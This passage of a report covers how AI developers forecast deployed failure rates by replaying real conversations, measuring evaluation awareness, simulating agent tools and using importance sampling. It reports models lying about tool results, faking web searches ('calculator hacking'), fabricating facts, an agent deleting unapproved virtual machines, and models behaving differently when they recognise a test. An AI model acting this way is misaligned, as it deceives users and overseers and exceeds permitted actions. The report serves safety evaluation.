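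The test score can't be converted to the rate in use by a fixed factor, because it was about 150 times that rate for hate and about 1,200 times for violence. The two figures can also move in opposite directions. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.1, unsafe answers to the prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate in use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000. On extremism, all four models in the study had a perfect score, while their rates in use ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000.

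Hand-written tests are also limited to failures that their writers have thought of. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

### From old conversations to a forecast

In June 2026 Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, published a method that tests a new model on ordinary conversations people have had with an older one. For example, a user might ask GPT-5.2 to add up some expenses and then ask for the total in euros. The researchers' software picks one of the user's messages at random, such as the request for euros, and deletes everything after it. GPT-5.4, not yet released, then writes its own reply. In the formula for the probability of failure in use, Σ I(*x*) · Op(*x*), the old conversations supply the situations *x* at roughly their real frequencies,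 and the new model's replies determine I(*x*).

An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. For each known kind, a grader (GPT-5 Thinking with written instructions) checks each reply for it, and the share of replies that show it is the forecast. The team then freezes the forecasts and the graders and, after the release, runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

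The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All are from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excludes Enterprise customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and other companies' software that calls the models directly, so its rates describe only part of the models' use.

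For GPT-5.4, the team forecast rates for 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or unsafe answers about self-harm, and most of the other nine concern deceptive conduct, such as inventing the result of a tool. The team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main analysis uses these later forecasts.

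### Forecasts against real traffic

The table shows six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
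| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The team had committed itself beforehand to comparing the simulation with the assumption that nothing would change, which simply reuses GPT-5.2's rates. For a forecast *p* and an observed share *q*, the score was

−[*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)],

where lower is better. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would be better). Its success on lying about tools roughly cancelled its failure on fabricated facts, and the miss on calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. Without that category, the simulation would still have been marginally behind.

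Some of the more favorable statistics also fail to distinguish the simulation from an assumption of no change. Across three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption of no change, and both have a median error of about 1.5-fold. Some categories are hundreds of times as common as others under every model, so almost any sensible forecast gets the broad pattern right.

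The assumption of no change cannot warn developers of a change, which is what they most need before a release. Williams and colleagues therefore also looked at categories whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Across three releases, they found 13 such changes in harmful content. The simulation predicted the direction of 12, and Challenging Prompts predicted seven. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the prompts nine times, about as often as guessing would be.

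Three of the prompts' six errors were on extremism, where every model scored zero, so the test could not predict any direction. Without extremism, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in nine of ten cases and the prompts in seven. The simulation was correct on all four large changes in GPT-5.4, but the other nine of the 13 cases come from earlier releases that the team analysed in retrospect. A developer also cannot tell beforehand which categories will change by a factor of 1.5.

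The simulation's rate forecasts were more accurate than the team's forecasts from Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). But the team corrected an error in the prompt-based estimates after seeing the results, and says this comparison should not count as confirmation. The forecasts made before the release gave *p* = 0.13.

### The largest miss

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. An automated audit of conversations later replayed with that model detected it, so the method could have given warning before the release. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The forecast was therefore wrong by a factor of about 21, whereas assuming that the rate would not change would have been wrong by a factor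 of three.

Such an error can arise because the replay differs from the real service or because users' conversations have changed. To separate the two, the team also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. Write *r*(5.4) for the real rate and *r*(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers conversations from GPT-5.2. Then

*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4→5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4)].

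The first factor changes only the conversations. The second keeps the model and the source of the conversations the same, so it captures the difference between replay and reality, like the reality gap of a driving simulator. The two factors can have opposite effects and partly cancel.

With a perfect replay, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The replay environment must therefore account for at least a factor of eight of the error in the calculator-hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they used different software from the system that serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since corrected.

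Forecast errors caused by changes in what people ask may be harder to remove. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks. This suggests using the most recent conversations available, but even those cannot contain requests that people will make only once a new tool exists. The replay also stops after one reply, so it misses any effect of the new model's answers on the rest of the conversation. In early experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

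GPT-5.4 remains the only release with a blind test of this kind. In the July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, the safety report released with that model, OpenAI says it had changed the simulation too much to check its GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. When it replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was again 1.5-fold, and several errors were too large to be chance.

### Can the model tell that it is a test?

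Even a perfect sample of conversations would give the wrong failure rate if the model behaved differently under test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways. They used GPT-5.2 to produce the replies and, in separate runs, to judge them. A detector classified each conversation as real use or a test. One monitor searched the model's written reasoning, its *chain of thought*, for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another searched for *metagaming*, any reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the work.

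| Source | Detector's answer is "test" | Model mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests involved schoolwork or users trying out the model. The 26.8% for scheming comes almost entirely from one test, about sabotaging safety research, in which the model mentioned an alignment test 44% of the time. In eight of the other 14 scheming tests, it never mentioned one.

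These results are good evidence that replayed conversations lack the usual signs of a test, but they do not show that a model could never tell a replay from a real conversation. The detector rated conversations one at a time and never compared a real reply with its replayed counterpart. Mentions of an alignment test also differed by more than chance would explain, with about 54 in real use and 21 in a replay sample of the same size.

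The detector's answers also do not show how a model behaves. It labelled every run of SWE-Bench, a public programming test, as a test, but GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment test during those runs. A model may be able to recognise a test when asked but not think about it while working, or think about it and act no differently. The replay of GPT-5.4 on its own conversations is more direct evidence about behaviour, since any effect of recognising the replay would contribute to the gap between replayed and real rates. In some categories, that gap is too large to rule out a moderate effect.

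### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Telling a model that it is being tested often changes its behavior. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, found that adding such a notice to every prompt reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found an effect in the less safe direction when requests were framed as hypothetical, with outright refusals falling by 5.8 percentage points across 37 open models.

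Part of the difference may come from what kind of test the model thinks it is taking. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates reasoning such as "the user is testing my ability to follow instructions" from reasoning about a test of the model's limits. Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned in the first way. A safety score could therefore overstate or understate the model's safety, depending on how the model interprets the test.

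Research on models that mention, unprompted, that they are being tested is less consistent. A LessWrong post, *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, describes work by Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute that found such statements inflate measured safety. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues that found only a limited effect.

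Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, help to explain why the effect of test recognition on safety is hard to isolate. They found 5,000 units in the open model QwQ-32B that behaved differently when its reasoning mentioned a test, and held those units at their usual values for the rest of its reasoning. The mentions almost disappeared and the model refused fewer harmful requests. But refusals also fell in runs that had never mentioned a test, and the loss of the mentions explained only 4–10% of the decrease. About half of the decrease occurred because the same units also contribute directly to refusing. Earlier experiments found less safe behaviour after suppressing a model's recognition of tests, but they may also have weakened refusal directly.

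If a model's output doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised the test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of all six open models they examined, yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no sign of recognition. Across prompts, the correlation between the internal signal and the written signs was below 0.19. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints (optional labels in program code) more often in tests than in use. After they removed every detected mention of the test from the models' reasoning, a gap of 7 percentage points remained in one model and 65 points in another. Because these models were deliberately trained to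 behave differently in tests, the experiment shows that such a gap can persist when the reasoning doesn't mention the test, but it doesn't show that such gaps are common.

### Simulated tools for agents

Replay is harder when the model acts as an agent, for example by editing files and running programs. Its next step depends on what its tools return, and an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task. The files and websites used in the original conversation may have changed since then. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

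Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4. The simulating model could look up what the tools had returned in the original run, search a database of past tool responses, and access network services in read-only mode. It could also run many commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time. The original run helps most when the new model takes similar steps. If the new model opens a file that its predecessor never opened, the simulator has to use the copy of the code or make up a plausible response.

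As a test of realism, GPT-5.4 judged which of two continuations was real and which was simulated. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information and 49.5% when the simulator had all of it, where 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart. The later GPT-5.6 Sol system card reports 42% with that model as the judge. The lower figure may be due to a stronger judge detecting flaws that a weaker one misses, but the model under test had also changed.

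Accurate failure rates matter more in a simulation than a realistic appearance. When the team replayed GPT-5.4 with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the original tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted that serious unauthorised actions, such as deleting data without approval, would be more frequent than with GPT-5.5, and monitoring of its use inside OpenAI found an increase of similar size. In one case, a user had allowed the model to delete three virtual machines. When it could not find them, it ran destructive clean-up commands on three others without asking. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that a simulation of Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, over more than 54,000 internal tasks produced about half as many serious warnings. OpenAI cautions in the GPT-5.6 card that employees' tasks differ from customers', so these results are a poor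 direct measure of safety outside the company.

### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators cannot use OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, when researchers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models. The resulting estimates of how often the models would misbehave were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often.

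In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For six categories related to work with tools, such as misstating a tool's output, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Outsiders can therefore use WildChat to help rank common failures in ordinary chat, but they can learn little from it about agents.

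Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deceptive and similar conduct from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, because a confident answer may look the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, a testing tool from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, the two rankings were almost the same (correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. They repeated the ranking with OpenAI's older o3 as judge and got nearly the same order, but o3 could share that preference.

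### Errors in the grading

All these rates depend on how accurate the graders are. Suppose a model fails in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches eight of the ten but also wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000. The measured rate will be 8 + 10 = 18 failures per 100,000, more than half of them false alarms. If a new model halves the true rate, the measured rate falls to 4 + 10 = 14, so a 50% reduction in failures looks like 22%.

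Comparing the forecast with real traffic cannot reveal this problem, because the same grader produces both figures and they can agree perfectly while both are wrong. People can find the false alarms by reading the flagged replies. Finding the missed failures takes much more work, because in this example a reader would have to check about 50,000 unflagged replies to find one.

OpenAI's system cards contain examples of such errors. According to the GPT-5.6 card, the grader for fabricated facts raises relatively many false alarms. That category also had one of the highest rates in the GPT-5.4 study and worsened the simulation's average score more than any other category. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI traced one test score to requests for translations of harmful text, which its rules allow.

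Many of the graders also rely on the chain of thought. A fact counts as fabricated only if the model's reasoning indicates it is untrue. If later models reason less legibly or leave out steps, the measured rate could fall even if what users receive doesn't change.

### Failures too rare to replay

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Replaying one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including such a failure, and replaying about 30 million would raise the chance to 95%. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that the method, as tested, cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages.

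An audit may miss a new kind of failure that occurs only once. The team assumed that its audit would catch any that appeared at least ten times among the 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 conversations would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were as many as ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would rise to 5%. The audit found no new kinds of misbehaviour, which supports the claim that none was more common than 2.86 per 100,000. But the main evidence that the audit works is its discovery of calculator hacking, which was fairly common in GPT-5.1.

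A failure that occurs in one in 10 million conversations would happen ten times a day on a service with 100 million conversations a day. Williams and colleagues suggest estimating the rate of failures too rare to observe directly by replaying a larger share of risky conversations than occurs in real use, then correcting for the difference. They add that this would still miss dangers from new abilities that the old conversations don't involve.

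## Estimating failures too rare to observe directly

Replaying extra risky conversations and then correcting for the excess, as Williams and colleagues suggest, is a standard technique for estimating rare events. It exists because plain random testing is so expensive. Suppose engineers draw *n* independent tests from the operational profile and use the share that fail as their estimate of the failure rate *p*. One test counts as 1 with probability *p* and as 0 otherwise, so its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the variance of the average is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Taking the square root and dividing by *p* gives the relative standard error ε:

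ε = √[(1 − *p*)/(*pn*)], so *n* = (1 − *p*)/(*p*ε²).

Estimating a failure rate of one in a million with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 million runs, in which engineers would see about 100 failures. By the rule of three, 3 million runs without a failure would show that the rate is below one in a million, but not how far below.

A standard error of 10% leaves roughly a one-in-three chance that the estimate is off by more than 10%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 3.84 times as many runs, or 384 million. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives a more cautious formula that does not assume errors follow a bell curve. It requires 2 billion runs, which would take one processor 63 years at one second per run.

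### Testing dangerous cases more often

*Importance sampling* means testing dangerous cases more often than they occur and reweighting the results to recover the true rate. The derivation starts from the formula for the probability of failure in use, Σ I(*x*) · Op(*x*). Let *q*(*x*) be the probability with which the engineers choose situation *x* for testing. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

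P(failure) = Σ I(*x*) · [Op(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] · *q*(*x*).

The weight of a situation *x* is *w*(*x*) = Op(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *q* is what statisticians call the *proposal*. The engineers sample situations from *q*, add up the weights of the tests that fail, and divide by the total number of tests.

Suppose they run 10,000 simulated encounters with the pedestrian detector and concentrate on people who are hard to see.

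| Encounter | Share in use | Share of tests | Weight | Tests | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in clear view | 98.9% | 20% | 4.945 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Person partly hidden | 1% | 40% | 0.025 | 4,000 | 4 |
| Person hidden until the last second | 0.1% | 40% | 0.0025 | 4,000 | 400 |

The raw failure rate is 4%, but the weighted estimate is

(4 × 0.025 + 400 × 0.0025) / 10,000 = 0.00011,

or 1.1 failures per 10,000 encounters, with a standard error of about 6%. Plain random testing would have produced about one failure in 10,000 runs and would have needed about 2.3 million runs for the same precision. The four failures with partly hidden people contribute only a tenth of the estimate but half of its variance, because each has ten times the weight of the others.

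The estimate still depends on how often each type of encounter occurs in real use. If people are hidden until the last second in 0.2% of encounters instead of 0.1%, the true failure rate is nearly twice as high.

The best proposal would choose only situations in which the system fails, in proportion to how often they occur. Every weight would then equal *p*, and a single test would give the exact answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing which situations cause failures and how likely they are, so practical methods try to approximate it.

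### How a missed failure produces a confident underestimate

Suppose the engineers had thought people in clear view were so safe that they assigned only 100 of the 10,000 tests to that group and split the rest equally between the two harder groups. Suppose also that the detector misses one in 5,000 people in clear view, perhaps because of an unusual coat. The true failure rate is then 3.1 per 10,000 encounters. There is a 98% chance that none of the 100 clear-view tests fails, and in that case the engineers will typically report about 1.1 per 10,000, with a standard error of about 6%. In the other 2% of cases, one failure with a weight of 98.9 raises the estimate to about 1%, more than 30 times the true rate.

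Statisticians call the estimate unbiased because its average over many repetitions would be correct. But a team that runs the test once will almost certainly get a figure that is much too low.

Arief and colleagues prove that the error can be even harder to notice. Their example has two separate failure regions. Let *X* be how late a pedestrian steps out, in standard deviations from the usual moment, and suppose the car hits anyone with *X* above 4 (very late) or below −3.6 (very early). If *X* follows the standard bell curve, the two regions have probabilities of 3.2 and 15.9 per 100,000, or 19.1 in total. Engineers who know only about the late failures might sample from a bell curve centred on 4. About half of their runs would fail, and 10,000 runs would give an estimate of 3.2 per 100,000 with a standard error of 2%. The true rate is six times as high. That curve produces a value below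 −3.6 only about once in 70 trillion draws, so more runs would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

A common precaution is to draw some tests from the operational profile. If a tenth of them come from that profile, no weight can exceed 10, which prevents the extreme overestimates. But those 1,000 ordinary tests would have only about a 15% chance of including an early pedestrian whom the car hits.

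Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound instead. They train a classifier to mark out a region that contains every failure, possibly along with some safe situations, and use importance sampling to estimate the probability of the whole region. A poor classifier then makes the bound loose rather than wrong. However, their guarantee that the region omits no failures requires that making a dangerous situation more extreme never makes it safe. This is plausible for the speed of a car that cuts in but false for the timing of a pedestrian, since one who steps out a second later may be safe because the car has already passed.

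### Searching for failures

A good proposal requires some idea of where the failures are. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes finding any failure (*falsification*) from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure.

The *cross-entropy method* can use the search for failures to build the proposal for the estimate. Engineers run a batch of tests, keep those that came closest to failing, move the proposal towards them, and repeat. In the late pedestrian example, they might start with 1,000 ordinary values of *X*. The latest tenth are all above 1.28 and average about 1.75, so the second batch comes from a bell curve centred on 1.75. The latest tenth of that batch are above 3.0, and their average after reweighting to the ordinary distribution, 3.3, becomes the next centre. About a quarter of the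 third batch are failures, and their reweighted average, 4.2, becomes the final centre. More than half of the tests from the resulting proposal will fail, compared with one in about 32,000 ordinary tests. The method is named after a measure of how far a proposal is from the ideal one, and choosing each centre by this averaging rule minimises that measure.

A single bell curve cannot cover both early and late pedestrians well, so engineers often use a mixture of several, but the search can still miss a failure region. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three failure regions in which an existing method missed the third and gave a biased estimate. Proposals that produced extreme values more often were more likely to find it. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) gives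 an example with four regions and a failure probability of 6.4 per 100,000, in which a cross-entropy sampler found only two of the regions. The researchers could recognise these errors because they had designed the examples and knew how many regions there were, but nobody knows that number for a driverless car.

*Multilevel splitting* approaches a rare failure in stages. Engineers might first run 1,000 simulations and keep the 100 in which the car came closest to a pedestrian. They then restart copies of those runs from the moment of closest approach, with new random events, and again keep the closest tenth. Six such stages reach an event with probability 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If the stages were independent, 6,000 runs would give a relative error of about 23%, while plain testing would need more than 18 million runs to do the same. But all the later runs develop from the ones kept early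 on, so if none of those was heading towards a particular kind of crash, the method may never reach it.

In *adaptive stress testing*, a learning program controls the car's surroundings and tries to cause a failure. At each moment it chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a sensor reading. It receives a reward for a collision and a penalty for unlikely choices. If the penalty is based on the logarithm of each choice's probability, the penalties add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the program learns to seek the most likely failure. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) describes the method in these terms. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) cautions that falsification methods,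 which search for failures, tend to converge on a single failure and leave the others unexplored.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies adaptive stress testing and a second search method to a commercial planner, which fails far less often than the simple driver models common in research. The team reduced the failures they found to a few underlying patterns, which caused collisions again in the same scenes and in similar ones. Preventing the search from settling on too few kinds of failure remains future work.

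Finding a failure by search does not show how often it will happen. Suppose a search finds that the car hits a pedestrian who walks at 1.3 metres per second, sets off 2.4 seconds before the car arrives, and pauses for 0.7 seconds. The probability of exactly those values is zero, so the engineers have to find out which nearby values also cause a crash and how often people behave that way. If a tenth of pedestrians walk at a dangerous speed, 1% set off at a dangerous moment and one in 500 pauses for long enough, and these are independent, the crash will happen in two of every million encounters. If only one in 50,000 pauses for long enough, it will happen in two of every 100 million, though the search could find the same crash in either case.

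The most likely single failure may not belong to the most common type of failure. A crash that requires very precise timing can be more probable than any one crash of another type, yet the other type can be far more frequent overall because it has thousands of slightly less probable variations.

### Highway driving with selected dangerous manoeuvres

Importance sampling is harder when a test involves a long sequence of choices by many drivers, because the test's weight is the product of the weights of all the altered choices. Suppose each altered choice has a weight of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The average weight is 1, but the average squared weight, which determines the variance, is 1.25. For a whole test, the average squared weight is 1.25⁶, or about 3.8, after six such choices and 1.25¹⁰⁰, or about 5 billion, after 100.

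In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) therefore altered as few choices as possible. In their simulated highway, every driver chooses among 33 manoeuvres each second, with probabilities taken from recordings of real driving in Michigan. For each manoeuvre available to a vehicle near the tested car, the simulator multiplies its natural probability by an estimate of how likely it is to lead to a crash, then adds up these products for each vehicle. At a critical moment, the vehicle with the highest total draws its next manoeuvre partly from these products and partly from its natural distribution, while the others continue to drive naturally. The simulator altered about six manoeuvres per mile, less than 2% of those around the car.

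The researchers tested two automated drivers in runs of 400 metres and counted how many they needed for a margin of error of 30%.

| Driver | Miles per crash | Plain simulation | With importance sampling | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from standard traffic models | 513,000 | 43.9 million runs | 87,400 runs | about 500 times |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 1.54 million | 141 million runs | 23,200 runs | about 6,000 times |

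The second driver crashed in 4.6% of the accelerated runs, nearly 300,000 times as often as in ordinary runs. The speed-up is much smaller than that because the weights were very uneven. About 1,070 crashes in the accelerated runs gave roughly the same precision as 23 crashes in ordinary runs.

The study provides good evidence that the weighting worked, because the researchers also completed the plain simulations and the two methods agreed within the margin of error, overall and for each of five types of crash. This check is possible only when plain simulation is practical. For the second driver, whose crashes were rare but whose software was simple, plain simulation took about 65 hours on 500 processor cores.

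The speed-up is less certain. In ten repetitions at each of three settings, the second driver needed on average between 2,270 and 9,400 accelerated runs, well below the 23,200 in the main experiment. The lowest of these averages may be too low, because a test that stops once its measured error is small enough can stop too early if it has not yet produced a crash with a large weight.

Feng and colleagues used standard models of how a car follows others and changes lanes to judge which manoeuvres were dangerous. The first driver was built from the same models, which should have made its crashes easier to predict, but the method also worked for the second, which had learned to drive differently. If a car has a fault that the models do not share, the manoeuvres that trigger it stay about as rare in the simulator as in plain testing, because the models do not identify them as dangerous.

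The group has since moved from highways to city streets. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that independent testers combine a set of fixed driving tasks with a crash-rate estimate from this kind of simulation. In *Part II*, they apply the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on a simulated copy of a Michigan test site with roundabouts and traffic lights. After about 3,500 laps and 936 hours of computing, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers.

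Autoware crashed three times per 1,000 miles, so plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. Because these failures are not rare, the result does not show how well the method measures a car that is nearly as safe as a human driver. The test was more useful for finding faults. In one small roundabout, a vehicle edging in at a particular position made Autoware replan its path and then get stuck. Autoware's developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

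The estimate also covers only part of the system. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of all other road users, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by failing to detect them. They checked the simulated traffic by comparing its crash rate, 2.93 per million miles, with the 3.00 recorded in Michigan. This agreement supports the simulated average, but it does not show how people would react to a car that stops without warning in a roundabout. Importance sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in the simulator, but it does not correct errors in the simulator itself.

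### Sampling from a less safe language model

A language model usually picks each word fragment at random, weighted by probability, so it can refuse a harmful request a thousand times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five open models. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

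| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged the answers, and with so many per request, even rare mistakes matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, these mistakes alone would lead it to report a harmful answer for 63% of the requests. Olmo's lower figure implies that the judge wrongly flagged at most about 2 in 100,000 of Olmo's harmless answers.

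To avoid generating 10,000 answers every time, the researchers made a less safe version of each model using *activation steering*. They compared the model's average internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then added the difference, multiplied by an adjustable strength, to the model's activity as it wrote. The altered model serves as the proposal. Each answer's weight is the probability that the original model would have written it, divided by the probability that the proposal would.

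Suppose the original model agrees to help with a certain request once in 10,000 times, and 60% of the answers that begin with agreement turn out to be harmful. The true probability of a harmful answer is 0.00006. If the steered model agrees half the time, 500 samples will contain about 250 that begin with agreement. The original model can then finish each answer, so that only the opening affects the weight, which is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 150 of the answers will be harmful, and the estimate is

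150 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.00006.

With 500 ordinary samples, there would be only a 3% chance of seeing even one harmful answer.

To keep the weights manageable, Angell and colleagues can let the original model take over partway through, mix the two models' probabilities at every step, and change the strength of the steering. Strong steering produces more harmful answers, but these may be unlike the ones the original model would give. They choose one setting for all the requests by using the cross-entropy method on a tenth of them.

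The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for two milder faults, inventing facts and telling users what they want to hear, on 20 questions each. But the comparison is weak for the rarest failures, where the method would be most useful. If the true probability is one in 10,000, the ordinary samples contain one harmful answer on average, and the researchers excluded requests whose samples contained none. The comparison therefore cannot verify an estimate such as 5 in a trillion, which the method gave for one request to Phi-4.

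Small changes in wording had large effects. The researchers had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request without trying to make them more likely to elicit harmful answers. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst paraphrase. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often people will get a harmful answer to the same question.

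False alarms also distort the estimate more under importance sampling. In the example above, a refusal has a weight of about 2, because the original model almost always refuses and the steered model refuses half the time. If the judge wrongly flags a single refusal among the 500 samples, the estimate rises by 2/500 = 0.004, nearly 70 times the true value. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators rarely have for commercial systems. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

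Angell and colleagues fix the request and consider the many answers a model might give. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a related problem, in which the model always gives its most probable next word fragment, and estimated how often a random input would make it produce one particular fragment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes how Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with a method that fits a distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolates to the rare fragment. Importance sampling was more accurate. Wu and Hilton drew their inputs from artificial distributions with known formulas, so the results do not directly give failure rates in ordinary use.

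### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, for example if the system can act outside the test. Evaluators can avoid this by measuring how close the system comes to failing in ordinary tests and extrapolating the trend to rarer cases.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, begin with the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call its *elicitation probability*. Two queries may both get a refusal on the first attempt, but one might get a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a billion. If query *i* has elicitation probability *pᵢ*, the chance of at least one harmful answer when people send *n* queries once each is

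1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*).

Much of this risk often comes from the few queries most likely to cause a failure. A test with 900 queries will probably miss the worst of the 90,000 that arrive after release, so the researchers forecast how likely that query is to cause one.

They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out the very small values. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Under fairly general conditions, the theory of extreme values implies that the far end of many distributions follows a straight line,

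ln S(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

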